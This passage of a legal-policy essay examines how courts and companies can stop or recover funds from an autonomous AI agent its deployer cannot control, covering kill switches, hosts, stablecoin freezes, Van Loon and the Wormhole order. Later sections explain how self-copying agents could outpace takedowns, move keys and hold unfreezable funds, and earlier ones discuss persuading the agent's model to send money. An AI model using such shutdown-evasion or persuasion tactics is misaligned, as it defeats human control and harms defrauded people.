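*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, with no administrator who holds a master key. Ending such an agent requires proof in a form the person accepted in their will: approval by a group of descendants, a court attestation or a community vote. The court attestation would presumably be an order carrying the court's cryptographic signature. This is attractive, but the program would need rules for which courts to recognise and what to do if a higher court reversed the order. For now, relying on five people who can read a judgment is probably more practical.

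A developer could also write a stop condition into the attested program. For instance, Pelican might check a public register every hour and stop selling if it found a court order against it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more thorough version called a "legal interlock", which checks each action against the relevant legal instruments before the agent takes it. The interlock also records how long the agent takes to stop after its legal authority ends. A deployer or a claimant could use this record as evidence of whether the deployer obeyed promptly.

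The order of the shutdown steps also matters. Perez compares some shutdowns to those at chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release operators are trying to prevent. The key to Pelican's ether exists only in the server's working memory, so a good stop routine would move the ether somewhere safe before ending the program.

A deployer that can only shut its agent down completely may also have to stop more than the court wanted. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A separate control to pause Pelican's sales would avoid that problem and let Pelican keep answering questions from existing customers.

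Developers who lock themselves out will object that thieves and censors could use any of these openings. The program cannot distinguish a thief with three stolen keys from three honest key holders. A government that wants to silence an agent can threaten the same people a court would ask for help.

Limiting the opening can deal with most of the risk of theft. If the quorum could use the wallet only to return each payment to the address it came from, a thief who stole three keys could force a refund but would gain nothing unless they had bought tokens. The refund instruction would be in the attested program, so buyers could read it before paying, and nobody could quietly expand it afterwards. It could also expire when the sale closed, much like the sunset clauses that Hu and Rong suggest.

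This design still has flaws. Many people pay from an exchange, which pools its customers' money, so the exchange might receive a refund without knowing which customer it belongs to. Key holders could also demand a bribe for not pausing the sale. That threat would be weaker if a pause lapsed after fourteen days unless the key holders published a court order.

Censorship is harder to prevent, because a program can't tell a just order from an unjust one. Having key holders in five countries would make it difficult for one government to intimidate them, but equally difficult for a court to enforce a legitimate order. It is better to limit what the key holders can do. For example, if they can stop the agent's token sales but not its publishing, a censor gains little by coercing them.

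### The order to return Pelican's ether

Lind built none of these openings into Pelican. If the buyers ask a court to order her to return the $200,000 in ether, she should object at once and bring the code, the certificate and an expert to show that she can't. A judge who accepts that evidence has no good reason to make the order, since Lind couldn't obey it and it could lead only to a contempt hearing.

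The judge could instead order the deployer to do things she still can, such as stop promoting the token, announce from her own account that the fund doesn't exist, identify the hosting company, and give the buyers' expert Pelican's source code and any records she still has. If she refused any of these, she would have no impossibility defence, and jailing her might well make her comply.

Lind could also write to Pelican and try to persuade the language model it uses, as players tried to persuade Freysa to give up its prize pool. If Pelican's program lets the model choose where to send money, a message explaining the false promise and asking for refunds might succeed. A judge could reasonably count this among the efforts that Lind has to make. She would need to be careful, because a public appeal would also alert thieves that Pelican might be open to persuasion.

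If the judge ordered Lind to return the ether anyway, the buyers could easily prove that she hadn't, because the ledger would show it still in Pelican's wallet. Jailing her wouldn't move the ether, but in Florida, where the Eleventh Circuit's decisions apply, she could be in contempt even after proving that she couldn't move it. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions apply in California, left that point open. If she had sealed Pelican to reassure buyers, long before any dispute, she would have a much better case than the Andersons or Lawrence.

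A refund power would have made the order easy to obey. Lind would have shown the order to the key holders, three of them would have signed, and Pelican's program would have sent the buyers the ether, worth 40 cents for every dollar they had paid.

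## Remedies against hosts, platforms and the agent's assets

A judge who accepts that Lind cannot return the ether or stop the sale can turn to the companies that keep Pelican running. Pelican rents a server, buys text from a model provider, advertises on a social media platform and keeps $300,000 in a token whose issuer can freeze it. Each company can act without Lind's password, and a court may be able to issue orders to them even if she never appears.

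### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how well the systems beneath an agent resist any single party's attempt to stop or change it. An agent is harder to stop if many machines in different places run it, if it alone holds its keys, and if it has money that doesn't depend on one provider. It is also harder to stop if nobody can alter its code, if changing the network's rules takes wide agreement, and if earlier choices limit what anyone can change later.

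They describe six layers beneath and around such an agent: cables and data centres, the internet's protocols, the blockchain, the market that rents out computers, the enclave, and the agent's own program. Each layer gives the agent some protection, but the agent stops if any layer it needs fails. How hard it is to stop therefore depends mostly on which necessary service is easiest to remove. Somebody at the hosting company can turn Pelican off in a minute, even if its enclave is very difficult to open and Ethereum is nearly impossible to shut down.

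Hu and Rong are more pessimistic. They argue that the operators at each layer have good reasons not to take responsibility for what happens in the layers above. A company that rents out an enclave cannot see what is running inside it, and Hu and Rong ask how anyone could be accountable for behaviour they cannot observe.

That is a good reason not to make the host pay for harm it knew nothing about, but it doesn't excuse the host from acting after a victim has explained the problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes this distinction. A hosting company is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it finds out and fails to act quickly. The buyers can also help the host find the right machine, because Pelican pays its rent from a public wallet and the ledger should show where the money goes and when.

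### What each company can do

The host can switch off the machine, pause it, or block its connections to particular websites. Pausing leaves the memory powered, so it should preserve the wallet's key, though the interruption may disrupt the program.

In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner blocked software for the Solana blockchain because it broke the company's terms of service. About a thousand of the network's machines went offline, and they accounted for roughly a fifth of the coins that secure it. Solana kept running on the remaining machines, but the same block would have stopped a program that ran on only one rented server.

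Hetzner acted under its own rules, but to compel a host to act, the buyers would need a court order that covers it. In American federal courts, an injunction generally binds the parties, their agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. A company that only rents out a server may not fall into any of these groups, so the buyers would do better to name it as a defendant.

A model provider can close the account through which an agent buys text. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and Delphi took the bot down. Governments can also give orders to model providers, as the American government did to Anthropic in June 2026. Cutting off the model would stop Pelican from writing new lies and would not endanger its key. It would work less well on a program that automatically tries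 another supplier, and not at all on one that runs an open-weight model in its own enclave.

Social media platforms can delete posts, lock an account or give it to somebody else. X suspended aiPool's account shortly after its sale. American courts have limited power to order these steps, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment over reviews on Yelp, but the California Supreme Court ruled that a judge could not order Yelp to remove them. In practice a victim can send the judgment to the platform as evidence that a post breaks its rules, and many platforms will act on it voluntarily.

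Stablecoin issuers can do more for victims than anyone else on the list. The smart contract that tracks the tokens usually lets the issuer block transfers from an address, even when they carry a valid signature. When the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of its USDC tokens at the sanctioned addresses. Tether said it would wait for a request from law enforcement. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to a different address, which lets it repay victims without the wallet's key.

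Exchanges matter once an agent, or somebody who has taken its money, tries to turn cryptocurrency into dollars. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an English insurer had paid hackers a ransom of 109.25 bitcoin, then worth $950,000. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court in London treated bitcoin as property, froze the coins and ordered the exchange to help identify the account's holder, although nobody knew who the hackers were. A court can protect an asset before anyone knows whom to sue, as long as the asset is held by a company that will obey the court.

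Intel and AMD can do less, because they cannot open a running enclave remotely or send it instructions. They can revoke a particular chip's certificate. Careful customers would then stop trusting programs on that chip, and a key-management service should refuse to give those programs keys. Revocation might prevent an agent from getting its wallet back after a restart, but it wouldn't interrupt an agent that is already running, and it would harm anyone else using the chip. There appears to be no published case of a chip maker doing this to stop an AI agent, or of a court ordering one to.

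### Van Loon and the contracts nobody could own

Governments can also pressure all these companies at once by listing an agent's addresses under sanctions law. The US government tried this with Tornado Cash and lost in court, partly because the software's developers had given up control of it.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office, listed Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. It had concluded that the service helped launder the proceeds of cybercrime, including more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The listing banned all dealings with Tornado Cash's property within American jurisdiction. OFAC eventually named 53 Ethereum addresses, including those of at least twenty smart contracts that nobody could change.

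Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The users lost in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Don Willett.

OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Act does not define property, so Willett looked at dictionaries and earlier cases. He concluded that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership normally includes a right to exclude others.

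The unchangeable contracts failed this test. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' control. Afterwards nobody could alter the contracts, delete them or stop anyone from using them. Willett pointed out that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

OFAC's own regulations had a longer definition of property, which included contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a person using one of these programs had no counterparty. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes an offer to whoever puts in a coin. But a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or unplug it, and nobody could shut down these programs. Willett also thought the programs were not a service, because a service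 involves human effort. He considered them more like a tool that people use when providing one.

The step from "nobody controls it" to "nobody can own it" is weak, because a gold bar that sinks with a ship may still belong to somebody who has no way of raising it. Willett's stronger point is that anyone could use the contracts at the same time and nobody could exclude anyone else, which in that respect makes them more like a published formula than a gold bar.

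The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It interprets one sanctions law and binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, or whether it had an interest in the contracts. He acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions power has real-world disadvantages, but said only Congress could fix them.

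The case did not go to the Supreme Court. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on March 21, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The department said it had used its discretion because of the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, as WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports. The department then argued that the judge had nothing left to decide. The users objected that OFAC was trying to escape a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April 2025 the trial judge agreed with the users, declared the listing unlawful and prohibited OFAC from enforcing it.

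### Why a sealed wallet is different

Even if *Van Loon* means that a locked agent is nobody's property, it doesn't follow that the coins in its wallet are nobody's property too. A lawyer defending the agent might plausibly argue that it does, since Lind can't shut down Pelican, just as Tornado Cash's developers couldn't shut down their contracts, but this confuses the program with the coins it controls.

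Nobody could exclude anyone from Tornado Cash's contracts, whereas the enclave excludes everyone from Pelican's wallet. Ether can be in only one wallet at a time, and whoever obtains the key can spend it, leaving none for anyone else. Willett distinguished smart contracts from an ordinary Ethereum wallet, which he described as an account that anyone with the address and private key can control.

A lock-out doesn't cancel legal title, and the money belonged to the buyers before they paid. If a lock-out did cancel title, a thief could destroy a victim's ownership by sending the stolen coins to a sealed wallet. The defence lawyer could argue that a right to exclude must belong to a person and that no person has the key, but a court is unlikely to accept that result. The parties are more likely to dispute whether the ether belongs to Lind or to the buyers she may have cheated.

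An agent could make its ether harder to reach by moving it into an unchangeable smart contract that releases it only under certain conditions. *Van Loon* suggests that OFAC could not then block the contract itself under the 1977 Act, but the ether inside still looks like property. OFAC offered licences to people who wanted to retrieve their deposits from Tornado Cash, which makes sense only if the deposits were still theirs.

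The ruling also gives little protection to an agent whose program somebody can update. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) explains that the judges distinguished unchangeable contracts from ones whose operators can update or disconnect them. If a deployer is locked out but three friends approve new versions, the agent still counts as updatable.

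### How much the sanctions achieved

Whatever their legal basis, the sanctions drove most users away. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume on Ethereum dropped by about 72 percent and stayed low. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, looked at Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025. They report that volumes on all three fell by more than 90 percent within a month and that few users returned after the sanctions ended.

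The sanctions were only one cause of the drop. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the listing, and companies took down the project's code and cut off services that its website needed. None of the three studies can show how much each contributed.

Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 ether, then worth $63 million, into the pools. The studies disagree about what happened after that. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances in all but the largest pool recovered to above their earlier level. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

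Cristodaro and colleagues' own figures make that hard to believe. Each pool takes in and pays out one fixed amount, so anyone can work out the balance from the number of deposits and withdrawals:

balance = (deposits − withdrawals) × fixed amount

In the pool that handles 100 ether at a time, they counted 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals, which leaves 129,400 ether. The three smaller pools bring the total to about 148,000 ether in June 2025, roughly a quarter less than 200,000, not two-thirds less. A larger pool generally makes it harder to tell whose money is whose. Tornado Cash had lost most of its traffic, but a patient criminal could still use it.

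A blockchain payment takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, and some of the people who run this process have refused Tornado Cash transactions. This contradicts Hu and Rong's claim that validators, who run the process, would break the network's rules and face penalties if they refused particular transactions. Ethermine, the mining group that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling the service's deposits and withdrawals after the sanctions listing. Specialised firms known as builders later chose what went into most blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues found that some validators in that period only ever accepted blocks without Tornado Cash transactions. Several large builders began leaving out these transactions after the trial judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023.

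But a refusal by most builders achieves little if a few disagree, because those few can include the payments that the others reject. Two builders came to produce more than half of the blocks that still included Tornado Cash transactions. Earlier research that Brownworth and colleagues cite found delays of only seconds. If a court persuaded most of Ethereum's builders to ignore Pelican's payments, the payments would probably still go through with little delay.

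### Suing the money

A government can pursue Pelican's assets without finding an owner by bringing a civil forfeiture case against the property itself. It must usually show that the property is more likely than not connected with a crime. Nobody has to be convicted first, but an owner who knew nothing about the crime can object. In June 2025 American prosecutors filed such a case against $225 million of Tether's tokens that they linked to investment scams. Forfeited money goes to the government first, and victims have to apply for a share.

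Private claimants can use similar reasoning. A fraud victim can often claim the lost money itself, or whatever it has since been turned into, ahead of the wrongdoer's other creditors. The English courts had allowed such claims to cryptocurrency for several years before Parliament passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. Bitcoin fits neither category, but under the Act a thing can still be property even if it belongs to neither.

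That removes an argument that Pelican's ether cannot be property. The Act does not specify which digital things qualify, who owns them or how to get them out of a wallet. The Law Commission, which drafted the reform, suggested that judges consider whether one person's use of a thing prevents another's. On that approach, ether would qualify, but a contract that everybody can use at once probably would not. The American judges in *Van Loon* reached a similar conclusion.

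Other rules deal with property that has no owner. In England, the Crown generally takes the property of a dissolved company and the estate of someone who dies without a will or close relatives. American states take over forgotten bank balances. These rules work because a bank or an executor can hand the property over. If Lind died without heirs, the Crown might own Pelican's ether but would be no more able to spend it than she was.

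The law on wild animals instead gives ownership to whoever first takes control. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York case, Lodowick Post was chasing a fox when Jesse Pierson killed it and took it. The court ruled for Pierson because a hunter gets no rights in a wild animal merely by chasing it. If an agent's money really had no owner, somebody who broke into the enclave and took the key might claim the money in the same way.

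This would be a bad rule for agents like Pelican. It would encourage people to attack enclaves and reward hackers with money that belongs to cheated buyers. Nearly all of the coins in an agent's wallet came from somebody, whereas a fox has never had an owner. A finder's fee would give people most of the same incentive to recover the key without taking the money from the victims.

### The Wormhole order

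The most useful precedent for reaching a wallet without its key began with a theft in February 2022, when a hacker took 120,000 ether, worth about $320 million, from Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The hacker later put some of the money into vaults through the website Oasis.app (unrelated to the enclave company Oasis) and switched on a feature that traded automatically when prices moved.

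For that feature to work, the hacker had to give Oasis.app's smart contracts permission to act on the vaults. A group of key holders at Oasis.app could change those contracts. On February 21, 2023, the High Court in London ordered the company to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The key holders changed the contracts, and the assets moved to a court-authorised third party's wallet. About $140 million was recovered after the hacker's loans were repaid. The hacker had the right private key throughout and never appeared in court.

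Many Oasis.app customers had assumed that only they could move the assets in their vaults, so they had reason to be uneasy. A less careful judge, or a thief with enough of the same keys, could have moved the assets the same way. But the order also shows that a court can require people with technical power over an asset to use it, even if they don't own the asset. If three of five key holders can approve a new version of an agent, a judge could order them to approve one that returns the money.

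Pelican has no such key holders, and its ether is in an ordinary wallet, so the order would not help Lind's buyers directly. It would become relevant if Pelican tried to earn interest by depositing the ether in a lending service whose contracts somebody can change.

### Agents whose owners have died

Hu and Fangting imagine a more organised way to deal with ownerless agents. Their Agent Inheritance Protocol (2026), a work of fiction written as a draft Ethereum standard from 2035, sets out how an agent would pass to the heir its owner had named.

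The agent subscribes to a register of deaths. When the register shows that the agent's owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common fund, much as ownerless property passes to the Crown.

Hu and Fangting then identify weaknesses in their own design. A thief could bribe people to report a living owner as dead, and the program would transfer the agent automatically. Someone who profits from the agent could also hide the owner's death. The most serious problem is that an heir who stands to receive a valuable agent as soon as its owner dies has a motive to kill the owner. To reduce these risks, Hu and Fangting add staked witnesses, waiting periods and a way for the supposedly dead person to object. Each safeguard again requires someone to act as a registrar or notary, a role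 the blockchain was meant to make unnecessary.

Hu and Fangting's comparison with feral animals suggests a simpler approach, since a government that can't catch every wild pig can still fence the farms. They expect websites to stop listing a feral agent, stablecoin issuers to freeze its tokens, and data suppliers to refuse to serve it. All three could happen under existing law, without a register of deaths, and would work equally well on an agent whose owner is alive but locked out.

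### An agent that moves and pays its own way

Most of these remedies depend on Pelican having one host. An agent that could copy itself to a new server whenever it lost the old one would be much harder to deal with.

On the scale in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, that would be a Level 3 agent, one step above Pelican. Its expected income must at least equal the cost of the model, other software, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It must also win a race against the hosts that remove it:

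rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

Suppose an agent has 100 copies, and each launches another every ten days on average. If hosts remove a copy after eight days on average, the population shrinks to about 47 in a month. If hosts take twenty days, it grows to about 450. The agent copies itself at the same rate in both cases, so whether court orders work could depend on how quickly they get hosts to act. An order that takes three weeks to reach each host would be too slow to stop the growth.

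Agents also need money to keep running. Dean Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, considers the cost of computing the one natural limit on how far agents can multiply. He expects competition to push down the pay for honest online work until it barely covers that cost, and worries that crime will pay better. Freezing an agent's stablecoins may therefore disrupt it more than removing any one of its servers, but this remedy fails if the agent keeps its savings in ether, which no issuer can freeze.

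There still seem to be several gaps to close before agents can support themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points to small errors that build up over long jobs, and to agents that break something that worked when they try to improve themselves. It also notes that few tests measure what an agent spends as well as what it earns. Some of its evidence is already out of date. It cites the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, on which the best agents completed 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard, and newer agents have since beaten that score. Doing the work is not the same as finding customers and making a profit, but it is probably unwise to plan on agents staying poor.

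Moving to a new machine is harder for a sealed agent because it must take its keys along. Either the old enclave checks the new one's certificate and sends it the keys, or both use a key-management service, whose operator a court can order to act. Sending the keys directly avoids that exposure, but a thief can then get them by breaking into any one of the machines that hold them.

People who launch such agents will often want some of the profit. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with their developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax once they have more than they need. It predicts that these arrangements will appear before fully independent copies do. An investigator can follow such payments on the ledger, and they might lead to one person with an account at an exchange even if the agent runs on forty servers in a dozen countries.

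### Recovering Pelican's money

Pelican runs on one server and has no copies, so the buyers have a good chance of stopping it and a fair chance of being repaid. The order in which they act matters a lot.

The buyers should start with the $300,000 in stablecoin and ask the issuer to freeze it, without warning Lind or announcing the request online. Pelican's program reads public messages, so a post by one of the buyers could prompt it to swap the tokens for ether. Once the tokens are frozen, the buyers will have time to prove who is entitled to the money. If the issuer can replace frozen tokens, it could then pay the buyers directly, returning 60 cents for every dollar they spent.

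If Pelican pays its rent in the frozen stablecoin, the freeze will make it miss the next payment, and the host may switch off the server, which would destroy the only key to $200,000 in ether. On the day of the freeze, the buyers should therefore also ask for an order that the host keep the machine powered and not restart it, and offer to pay the rent themselves.

They also need to stop the sale while keeping the server running. X could hide Pelican's posts but leave its private messages working, which would protect new buyers while somebody tries to persuade the model to send refunds. If X refuses, the host can block the connection to X, though the buyers would then need another way to reach the program. They should wait until persuasion has failed before asking the model provider to cut off access, because the program can't be persuaded without its model.

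Leaving Pelican running is also risky, because a stranger might persuade it first. A judge could allow a week or two, then order the host to pause the machine while an expert considers whether the key can be extracted. That may well be impossible, because the expert would normally have to cut the power to attach the necessary equipment.

In that case the court could still declare that the ether belongs to the buyers. That declaration could help them later, because the address is public. If the ether ever moved, because Lind had kept a secret copy of the key or a thief had found one, the buyers could trace it to an exchange and ask for another freeze. But if the server fails and no copy of the key exists, the buyers will own $200,000 of ether that they can never spend.
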